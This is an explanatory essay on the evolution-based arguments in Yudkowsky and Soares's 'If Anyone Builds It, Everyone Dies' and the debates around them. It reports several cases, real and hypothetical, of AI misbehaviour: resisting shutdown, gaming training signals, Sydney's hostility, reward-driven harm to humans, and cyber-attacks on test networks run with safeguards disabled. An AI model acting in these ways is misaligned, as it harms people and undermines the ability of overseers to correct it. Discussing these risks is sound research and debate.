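# The argument from human evolution in Yudkowsky and Soares's "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

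## What does the book argue from human evolution?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book for general readers about the danger of superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on this danger, and Soares is its president. Little, Brown published the book in the United States on 16 September 2025. The British edition followed two days later with a different subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. MIRI wrote in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) that one of the book's main purposes was to get everyone talking about the subject, not just policymakers and technical people.

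Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and an understanding of AI like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Soares made a slightly weaker claim in an interview with Yascha Mounk, calling this "the most likely outcome". *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, identifies three explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to support the first two premises.

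Yudkowsky and Soares also put a long set of questions and answers online, arranged by chapter. *Resources for Introduction* describes the printed book as standing on its own and covering the entire core argument, with the online supplement for readers who have a particular question or objection. The supplement matters for the argument from evolution because it contains a good deal of what they say about apes and general intelligence.

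### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on AI and selection, lists as variation, differences in fitness, and heritability. If individuals differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring take after their parents, the helpful traits spread without anyone planning it.

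In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels as an example. Some ancestral squirrels had a slight instinct to hide nuts, and they survived winter a little more often than the rest. Over many generations, this produced squirrels with a compulsion to hoard. A squirrel plausibly doesn't know that hoarding provides food later, let alone that it helps to spread genes.

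Selection favours higher inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies that its relatives carry. An animal can therefore spread its genes by helping its kin as well as by having offspring. W. D. Hamilton gave the standard rule in 1964. A gene for helping relatives spreads when r × b > c, where c is the reproduction the helper gives up, b is the reproduction the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings). For example, if an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more, r × b is ½ × 3 = 1.5. This is more than the one offspring given up, so genes for that behaviour spread.

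Companies train modern AI systems by a method called gradient descent. Such a system is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that the weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless, and that an automatic process then adjusts every weight slightly for each example in the training data, depending on whether that weight made the correct answer more or less likely. The process repeats this billions of times. In symbols, each step replaces a weight w with w − η × dL/dw, where L is the system's error, dL/dw is how fast the error grows as w grows, and η is a small step size.

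Natural selection works on whole organisms and random mutations, while gradient descent calculates which way to push each weight. Yudkowsky and Soares are interested in what the two share, which is that a simple process repeatedly improves a score and produces a mind that nobody designed. Chapter 2 of the printed book, "Grown, Not Crafted", is about this. "Engineers failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it", they write on page 38, in a line that Mark Huntington (2026) quotes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the supplement, they use the parallel to answer people who doubt that anyone can build what they don't understand. They argue in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don’t even understand intelligence?* that evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding at all, so understanding can't be a requirement.

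### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Chapter 1, "Humanity's Special Power", is about how the ability to think put humans in charge of the planet. One of the parables that open the book's chapters makes the same point. James Ball (2025) retells it unsympathetically in *The end is nigh*. Gods compete for dominion, each on behalf of a single species. Two million years ago, an obscure ape god declares that the game is already won, though it will take a few more moves. The other gods are baffled, because smallpox can kill humans and scorpions can poison them, but the ape god has noticed that humans can think.

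Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (acting to bring about some outcome). On this definition, a superintelligence is a mind much better than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering problem. It need not be conscious or resemble a human brain. In the supplement page *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare the word "intelligence" with "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn some other kind of energy into motion. By the same standard, the stock market can predict tomorrow's share prices but little else, and the chess program Stockfish can steer only a chessboard.

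The supplement also has an argument for distinguishing prediction from steering, which bears on what AIs would want. Prediction has an objective score. Suppose an AI thinks that one outcome has an 80 percent chance of happening. If its trainers reward it with the probability it gave to whatever then happens, it can raise its average score by exaggerating. Answering "100 percent" scores 0.8 on average, while an honest "80 percent" scores only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term, but exaggerating scores higher either way.) If the trainers reward the logarithm of the probability instead, the honest answer scores best on average, because 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.8. AI developers use a logarithmic score to train their systems to predict. And since there is only one reality to check predictions against, two minds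 with the same information will tend to agree more as they get better at predicting.

Nothing similar holds for steering, since two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal here to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It shows that if an agent's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The theorem doesn't specify which outcomes get high numbers. So they argue that more training makes an AI's predictions more accurate without automatically bringing its goals closer to what people consider good. They also think a developer couldn't get around this by building a pure predictor, because predicting the physical world well sometimes takes experiments, and an experimenter has to plan and change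 course, which is steering.

### Generality as the power to learn

A mind can predict and steer very well in one narrow field, as Stockfish does in chess. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans stand out for the breadth of fields they can learn. They illustrate this with animals in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but neither would survive the other's dive. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed, even though their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than building a spear.

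No human is born knowing how to build a moon rocket, and our ancestors were never selected for that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans must have inherited an ability to learn about things they weren't born understanding. They therefore advise judging how general a mind is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. They treat generality as a matter of degree. Mice can learn a maze, but people can learn stranger and more complicated things and are better at putting the pieces together. The chess computer Deep Blue couldn't even play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, were more general. They went on to break records in chess and excel at Atari video games, but they couldn't have handled a task like fetching milk from the shop.

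Yudkowsky and Soares suggest what more general learning might consist of by imagining two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate turn-by-turn routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map until she knows the town's layout. Alice may be quicker on her usual trips, and Beth has to spend more time planning hers. But Beth can drive somewhere new without directions, which Alice would struggle to do. Beth can also use what she learned for other things, such as avoiding rush-hour traffic or even laying out the streets of another town.

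This is an illustration, not a theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. They roughly describe one mind as more general than another if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but they say they can't make this a formal definition because they have no way to quantify environments or challenges. "We're unsatisfied too," they write. In a note on the page, they mention that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a formal definition of "universal intelligence" in 2007, but they build nothing on it. Without a theory, they turn to what anyone can observe, and humans are the best-known case of general intelligence arising.

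### The capability inference

Call the step from the gap between apes and humans to possible jumps in AI ability the *capability inference*. (The label is not the authors' own.) The printed case in Chapter 1 is broader: intelligence made humans the dominant species, so a greater intelligence could take their place. The claim about jumps appears in the supplement, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, and it comes to this:

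1. Human brains and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, and the main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger.
2. The brains of human ancestors reached that size by small steps, with no sudden change.
3. Humans nevertheless ended up able to do things, such as going to the moon, that are far beyond any chimpanzee.
4. So intelligence probably has at least one threshold effect, a large change in outcome that comes from a small, smooth change in something underneath.
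5. Therefore small, steady improvements in AI could also produce a sudden and very large gain in ability.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in the page's title with "Probably". They don't claim to know what changed in hominids (the book's word for early humans and their ancestors, though biologists use it for all great apes, including humans). It may have been communication, or abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. Since nobody knows, nobody can tell how close a current AI is to a similar threshold, or whether AIs have the same thresholds at all. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect jumps because AIs may become able to build smarter AIs, which build still smarter ones. This reason doesn't depend on apes, and it also appears in the printed book.

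Yudkowsky and Soares say their thesis does not depend on the capability inference. It requires AIs to keep getting better at prediction and steering until they surpass humans, and it makes little difference whether that happens quickly or slowly. A fast takeoff (a rapid rise of AI from below human ability to far above it) would leave people less time to react. Yudkowsky and Soares compare waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when the hominids are halfway to the moon.

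### The goal inference

Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", puts the same ancestors to a different use. The step from humans' departure from genetic fitness to AIs that want things they were not trained to want can be called the *goal inference*. It is in the printed text and belongs to the core argument, while the supplement fills in the mechanism. In outline:

1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by one measure, inclusive genetic fitness.
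2. Humans came to want other things, such as sweet food and companionship, which in the ancestral environment tended to go along with fitness.
3. As humans gained intelligence and technology, those wants came apart from fitness (sucralose and contraception are the usual examples).
4. Gradient descent also shapes a mind by a score, and it too strengthens whatever inner drives happen to raise that score.
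5. Therefore a superintelligence that people grow in this way will almost certainly want something other than what they were training for, and the difference will matter most once it has more power than it had in training.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that selection produced a desire for sweetness rather than for fitness itself because simple urges could evolve before the ability to understand fitness. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need to understand what winter is, what eating is for, and how both relate to mating. Its ancestors had to survive winter long before any of them had a brain that could do this, and mutation could much more easily produce an urge to hide nuts. Similarly, it was easier for genes to connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system than to connect that system to a concept of nutrition. *Brittle Unpredictable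 Proxies* argues that gradient descent also tends to use whichever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away.

They add that the training data is ambiguous, which would be a problem even if training somehow produced only far-sighted planners with no squirrel-like urges. "Do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you are being helpful" can fit the same examples equally well, so a good score doesn't show which one the AI has learned. AI Frontiers describes one possible outcome, in which an AI whose training rewarded signs of human approval discovers, once it has enough control over its surroundings, that the best way to get them is to drug people into looking happy.

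Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that a superintelligence would pass through a squirrel-like stage and keep some of the odd drives it had then, but they call this just one example of how things could go wrong. They are much more confident that any method of growing such a mind will run into complications of some sort. In a passage that Huntington quotes from page 74 of the printed book, they describe the preferences of a mature superintelligence as "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

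That claim is stronger than the list's conclusion, since a mind could want something its makers never intended and still leave people alone. It also assumes that a superintelligence would want anything at all, which is the subject of Chapter 3, "Learning to Want". Yudkowsky and Soares get from strange wants to human extinction by adding that almost any goal takes resources, and that humans live on those resources. This doesn't require malice, which AI Frontiers explains by comparison with orangutans. Most people bear orangutans no ill will, but people destroy their habitat anyway because they have other plans for the land.

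## How much of the argument comes from earlier MIRI writing?

Most of the argument comes from earlier MIRI writing. Yudkowsky described the biology behind the goal inference in 2007 and gave an early version of the capability inference in 2008. Soares joined the two in 2022. The book's main addition is the link to how companies now train AI. This link matters a good deal to the argument because in 2007 Yudkowsky blamed the outcome on a kind of stupidity in natural selection that he thought human engineers didn't share.

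### Many drives and no concept of fitness

In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why evolution, which selects only for inclusive genetic fitness, didn't produce animals that want only that. He thought such an animal was possible in principle. It wouldn't need hunger, because it would eat once it understood that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would give up sweets as soon as they harmed its chances of reproducing. It wouldn't need curiosity either, if it knew that ancestors who investigated things had left more descendants.

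Yudkowsky's explanation, which the supplement still gives, is that simple rewards evolved long before any animal could understand fitness. Selection for fitness alone produced many separate desires, or, as he puts it, "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When hominids later began to reason about many subjects, they reasoned about how to get what they already found rewarding. Yudkowsky calls this "a relatively simple hack", much simpler than rebuilding the mind around fitness, a concept that no human had before the twentieth century.

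Yudkowsky was glad of this result, since he found the alternative, a galaxy full of efficient replicators, dull. He attributed it mainly to evolution being stupid. He wrote that a human engineer who had just invented a reasoning mind would have stated the goal explicitly and left the rest to the reasoning. So the essay by itself gives no reason to expect the same splintering in an AI that people write by hand. Yudkowsky even allowed that the splintering might be temporary, because another billion years of selection might produce true fitness maximisers.

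### Why chimpanzees didn't keep up

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson expected something gradual, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of these disputes. Yudkowsky's post *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who know the history of the universe but have never seen an intelligence. The Skeptic allows that brains might design things 50 percent faster than natural selection does. The Believer guesses a thousand times faster, which is still far too low. His boldest forecast is that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in ten years.

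The Skeptic also can't see why hominids should far surpass chimpanzees, since the two share 95 percent of their genome and chimpanzees ought therefore to be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The Believer suggests that the returns on a more complex brain might be discontinuous. He guesses that learning might compound during childhood, or that a single missing part might separate "walking and flying", among other possibilities, but he admits that he doesn't know. Seventeen years later, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar admission about hominids in the online supplement.

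Yudkowsky wanted the dialogue to stop readers from dismissing a forecast only because it sounded absurd. He didn't offer it as proof. When a commenter asked how it was not a surface analogy, he replied, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended."

Hanson answered that proto-humans who stumbled on an important improvement in the brain had almost no way to pass it to chimpanzees, so it could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations also travel by imitation and conversation, which limits how far ahead an innovator can get. Hanson asked what would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that a person can't install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. This explains why humans might fall behind AIs, but it doesn't answer Hanson's other question of why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon reach the other AIs.

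### Brain growth as evidence

Yudkowsky (2013) turned the parable into an argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which asks how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He borrowed the number k from nuclear reactors, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor k was only 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Thinking that AI self-improvement will fizzle out amounts to thinking that k is below 1 because each improvement is much harder to make than the last. Yudkowsky's main evidence against this view is hominid evolution.

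Yudkowsky takes natural selection to have worked the same way throughout mammalian history, through random mutation and recombination, with no foresight. If such a crude process kept finding improvements at a steady pace, they can't have been getting much harder to find. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each stage had taken ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He concedes that nobody can measure how much smarter each species was than the one before.

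His less obvious argument starts from the human brain's energy use, which is roughly 20 percent of the body's supply. Selection should distribute energy so that one more unit adds about as much fitness in the brain as in the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking added little fitness, or extra neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink and the rest of the body should get the energy it no longer needs. Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made additional brain more worth having, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

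Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious objection that the pressure on hominid intelligence probably wasn't constant, since the more hominids did with their brains, the more they competed by brainpower. He answers with two standard formulas. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. With a 3 percent advantage and 500,000 individuals, this gives a 6 percent chance and 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06 percent and the wait about 87,500 generations, a large part of the few hundred thousand generations since the split from chimpanzees. So if the benefit of each new mutation had fallen sharply, hominid brains would almost have stopped evolving. Yudkowsky also thinks that in that case other species would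 have nearly caught up. He points out that millions of species are poisonous, and none has pulled far ahead in the "poison niche".

I find no large hole in the reasoning about energy, but it establishes less than a takeoff.

The evolutionary record counts against sharply diminishing returns on the way up to humans. Returns could still fall off above the human level, but Yudkowsky sees no reason why they should start to do so just there. He acknowledges that the record yields almost no numbers, since most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is probably in how their brains are wired. He also considers whether the human advantage was a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate knowledge, and gives arguments on both sides without settling the question. Humans may have barely crossed that threshold, since AIs could copy whole skills to one another. But the first small ability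 to accumulate knowledge may be worth more than a large later increase in it.

On Hanson's question about spreading, Yudkowsky leaned towards thinking that a single AI would pull ahead, but he no longer found the alternative unthinkable. He argued that humans would tend to miss out in either case unless some AIs specifically wanted to help them. The report discusses AI goals separately and briefly, and doesn't use the evolutionary argument there. Yudkowsky still thought it should be possible, "in principle and in difficult practice", to design an AI with preferences its programmers had chosen.

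### Thresholds in the 2021 dialogues

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed GPT-3, an early large language model, in one of a series of transcribed chats from 2021. Ngo said he had once found it fairly compelling that "humans foomed (by biological standards) so AIs will too" ("foom" is slang for an explosive gain in ability). On looking closer, he had come to think that a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human gain, and that AI training would have no equivalent shift.

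Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have advantages of their own, since nobody can join human brains together or run more of one. More generally, he said, complicated systems often contain thresholds. Human history had one, involving communication or culture, so people should expect "some weird thresholds" in AI too, though not necessarily the same one. This is close to what the supplement now argues. The 2013 claim was different, and required only that returns not fall off steeply.

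Ngo's objection resembles Hanson's. Ngo argued that early humans had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, and would have developed more gradually if they had. AIs, in contrast, arrive among people who can do whatever the AIs can't yet do. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and expected little effect on GDP until AI could bypass human economies altogether. He also conceded that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein was "a little broader" than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players. He said GPT-3 was some evidence for a rival view of AI progress, but it didn't persuade him that a vastly larger version would match a human.

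Yudkowsky and Christiano argued the same September over *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a passage in which Christiano doubted that the ape-human gap is a good guide, because chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology or culture. In a follow-up discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger of MIRI reduced the inference to one sentence: "General intelligence took over the world once." Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, preferred to start from how rarely new technologies have a sudden, enormous impact. He used 5 percent as a starting figure and saw no reason to treat the human brain as a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. Bensinger's version is hard to deny and needs no data on brain size, but it shows only that a takeover by AI is conceivable, not how likely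 it is.

### The sharp left turn

Soares combined the two inferences in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some team will eventually have an AI whose abilities carry over far beyond its training, into fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thought it probably won't need training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He argued that the good behaviour it learned in training will fail to carry over at the same moment, and he called this the "sharp left turn".

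His example is the apes that became human. Their abilities still worked in new settings, but their drives no longer matched fitness there.

Soares thinks abilities generalize better because a mind can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, as arithmetic underlies every way of counting apples, so capable minds tend to converge on it. What a mind uses its abilities for is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable makes it converge on what the trainers want. The supplement's contrast between prediction and steering is much the same idea. An AI with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, so growing ability works against any training to accept shutdown.

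A defender of Soares complains in *Sharp Left Turn* that readers often miss this part and take the post for a simple observation about what generalises. The complaint is fair. Evolution is only one case, so the prediction has to depend on the proposed mechanism. A commenter on the original post argued that any successful way of aligning AI will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution, so citing evolution alone can't show which proposals will fail. Soares acknowledges one such difference, that people can foresee the problem and adjust how they train AI.

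He also said he wasn't talking about self-improvement. Humans outstrip other animals even though they can't redesign their own brains. By contrast, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) was about reinvestment, meaning the use of cognitive gains to produce further gains.

### The 2025 version and Collier's charge

The goal inference is almost the same in the book, but the engineer's role is different. The 2007 version contrasted evolution with an engineer who could simply write the goal in. In the 2025 book, the engineer runs gradient descent and can't do this, which is why "grown, not crafted" matters to the argument. The book also has examples from language models, including "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage.

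The capability inference is less important than it was in 2013, when it was central evidence. Its claim about jumps is now in the supplement, which treats it as unnecessary to the thesis. Yudkowsky, who once hoped to design a friendly AI, now calls for people to stop building superintelligence.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that the changes are superficial. She writes that the AI Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 was hand-coded and that he was sceptical of neural networks for years, which he has since admitted was a mistake. She argues that the architecture, the training methods and the requirements for progress are all different now, but the core story is the same. She expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the dangers of superintelligence don't depend on architecture, and asks why, in that case, they spend a chapter on how AIs are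 grown. Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AIs would have alien values, when he assumed people would craft AIs rather than grow them.

Collier adds that the fact that AIs are grown might even count against the book's argument, because today's systems learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking. Their failures have had understandable motives, and developers have made open hostility like Sydney's very rare. She agrees that the same fixes may not work on much more capable systems, but objects that the book uses present-day AI as evidence when it supports the thesis and dismisses it otherwise.

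The best reply to Collier accepts her history but disputes her conclusion. Yudkowsky used evolution as an example of a grown mind when he still expected programmers to write AI by hand, and AI development later became more like evolution. He had a separate argument about hand-written AI, that human values are too complicated to write down as a simple principle. The two methods can fail for different reasons, and the book's chapter on growing AIs gives the reason that applies to current AIs. The training method also still matters if there is a sharp left turn, contrary to what Collier suggests. In the ape example, the drives existed before the leap in ability, and the method of selection had determined what they were.

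This answers the charge of inconsistency better than the charge of not updating. Yudkowsky and Soares have changed their premises, but mostly by arguing that the conclusion doesn't need one of them, first self-improvement and later a fast takeoff. That is consistent with an argument that has several independent supports, but also with one they were reluctant to give up. Successful predictions would help to show which it is. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would do before reaching general intelligence, Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind". Soares said in 2022 that he could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AIs passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He couldn't specify the thresholds but hoped to recognize them.

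## Does the gap between apes and humans show that AI abilities could jump?

The gap between apes and humans shows that a very large jump in ability is possible, but it gives little reason to expect AI to make one at any particular point. Culture probably explains much of the gap, and AIs learn from human culture from the start.

### Small changes with large effects

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses a nuclear chain reaction to explain thresholds, as Yudkowsky did in 2013. Nothing unusual happens inside the uranium as the average number of new neutrons per neutron rises past 1, but the results are very different. If a reaction starts with one neutron and each neutron produces 0.99 new ones on average, the expected number after 1,000 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the reaction has almost certainly died out. If each produces 1.01, about 2 percent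 more, the expected number is about 21,000, which is nearly 500 million times as large.

Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar may have happened as hominid brains grew. Human brains are wired somewhat differently from chimpanzee brains and have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but they have no extra engineering module that would explain how people got to the moon.

The analogy to a nuclear chain reaction explains what a threshold is, but it can't show that intelligence has one. Physicists can measure the multiplication factor of a lump of uranium, but nobody has a comparable measurement for minds. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that language and science may not be thresholds for AIs, which had some of both from the start. AIs may instead lack something that hominids had, such as good long-term memory, and improve suddenly once developers add it.

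Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a similar increase in model size might be enough to cross the next threshold, "or maybe not". Their own figures allow a rough test. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 1.8 trillion, which is 1,200 times as many. OpenAI therefore made the equivalent of between five and six ape-to-human increases in roughly four years (3.5⁵ is about 525 and 3.5⁶ is about 1,838). GPT-4 was far more useful than GPT-2, but it didn't surpass humans the way humans surpassed chimpanzees.

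So an increase of this size isn't enough in general. The next one could still be, because several increases below a threshold would also have little visible effect. Parameters also aren't equivalent to neurons, and nobody knows which animal's brain GPT-2 is comparable to. By itself, the ratio of human to ape brain size predicts almost nothing about AI. Whether we can infer a similar jump in AI depends on why the larger brain made such a difference.

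### Brains or culture

One answer is that the brain mattered mostly because it let people accumulate culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans without know-how passed down from others are not much more intelligent than apes. In his account, when there is useful know-how to learn, natural selection favours brains that can absorb it, and people with those brains then accumulate more. Most species never start this process, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and there is little to learn from others until they have discovered something. Henrich speculates that living on the ground helped our ancestors start it by freeing their hands and drawing them into larger groups.

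Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the difference between chimpanzees and humans "zero-to-one". Humans have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, chimpanzees have neither, and a step from none to some can happen only once. Vinding adds that most of the leap happened over thousands of years between early and modern humans, who presumably had much the same potential to learn. By this reasoning, we should not expect a better brain in a single machine to repeat the leap.

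This is a serious problem for an argument from brain size, but a much less serious one for an argument from thresholds in general, because Henrich's feedback loop is itself a threshold effect. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, a psychological study of human social learning, describes how researchers look to "runaway" processes of this sort to explain why brains tripled in size so fast. Vinding's claim that the step can't recur is more relevant to AI, but it depends on there being only one such step. Direct copying of skills between AIs, a possibility Yudkowsky raised in 2013, could be another.

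In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans have more of every kind of intelligence than apes or a special talent for learning from others. If humans have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every task. If they have a special talent for social learning, children should pull ahead on social tasks first. The researchers gave 16 physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but hadn't started school. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, or working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

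The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59 percent. The chimpanzees did better than the children at using the stick and at adding quantities together. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 percent right and the two ape species between 33 and 36 percent.

The comparison has limits. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so many of them were far more mature than the children, and a human experimenter ran the social tests, which may have favoured the children. It is also unclear how well the tasks measure the abilities that large brains provide. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests. Still, the comparison counts somewhat against the idea that the human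 brain is a scaled-up ape brain, since human toddlers had no overall lead over chimpanzees in physical reasoning despite having brains roughly three times larger.

### What evolution lost and what it selected for

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, uses the cultural explanation to argue that the human case is no guide to AI. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he notes that animals learn all their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Suppose a human brain makes two updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. So when humans began to pass on their knowledge, they could build on an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost.

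AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and the weights keep what the system learned. Pope concludes that AI can't make a comparable jump by keeping learning that used to be lost. He thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AIs take over AI research or start to seek out their own training data, but he expects these routes to be less abrupt and easier to study in advance.

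Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that both routes closely resemble human culture, since people also work out how to teach one another and create teaching material. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in AIs. Pope's account of the biology is also slightly too simple. Herrmann and colleagues mention that some other apes pass on behaviour socially, which leaves open why learning accumulated so much more in our line. If weak long-term memory is holding AIs back, as the supplement suggests, AIs lose some of what they learn too.

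Paul Christiano's objection that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology depends on his more general claim that a process tends to gradually improve the quantity it optimises, while other quantities can change abruptly. A few simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, and Christiano expects them to find such changes as they go.

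Richard Ngo put a 50 percent probability on one part of Christiano's argument, that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. One reason to doubt this part is that culture may suddenly become much more useful even under steady selection. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for about 1/(1 − p) learners on average, so raising p from 90 to 95 percent doubles the average from 10 learners to 20. Ngo put only 30 percent on the other part, that developers will continually pursue whatever makes AIs more capable. Researchers overlook things too, and AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. If the two parts are independent, these figures imply a 15 percent chance that Christiano's argument is right. Ngo nevertheless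 moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because he considered the whole discussion speculative.

In a 2021 dialogue with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that there must be some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain that produces very broad ability, regardless of what selection happened to favour. He reasoned that natural selection can't add many genes in a few million years, yet humans became able to master a great many new fields. He also rejected the intuition that a system with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact, arguing that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but none has got 10 percent of the way to the moon.

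The gap between apes and humans is a good argument that a short route to general intelligence exists. It is a weaker argument that AI developers will find that route suddenly. Yudkowsky conceded part of this, agreeing that the curve of progress should look at least somewhat different when people are optimising for generality, and that gradient descent follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

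### Smooth and sudden progress in recent AI

AI progress so far has been mostly smooth, though it has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI has a 50 percent chance of success. It calls this length the AI's time horizon. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fits much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a fixed date.

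METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the rate from 2024 on at tenfold a year. The older trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but early that year a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made a month before felt much too conservative. This is faster exponential growth, still far from a break like the one between apes and humans. However, METR has warned since May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a jump beyond that point might not show up.

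Other results look far more abrupt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AIs can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over its hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no deliberately planted way in, but it also had no active defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

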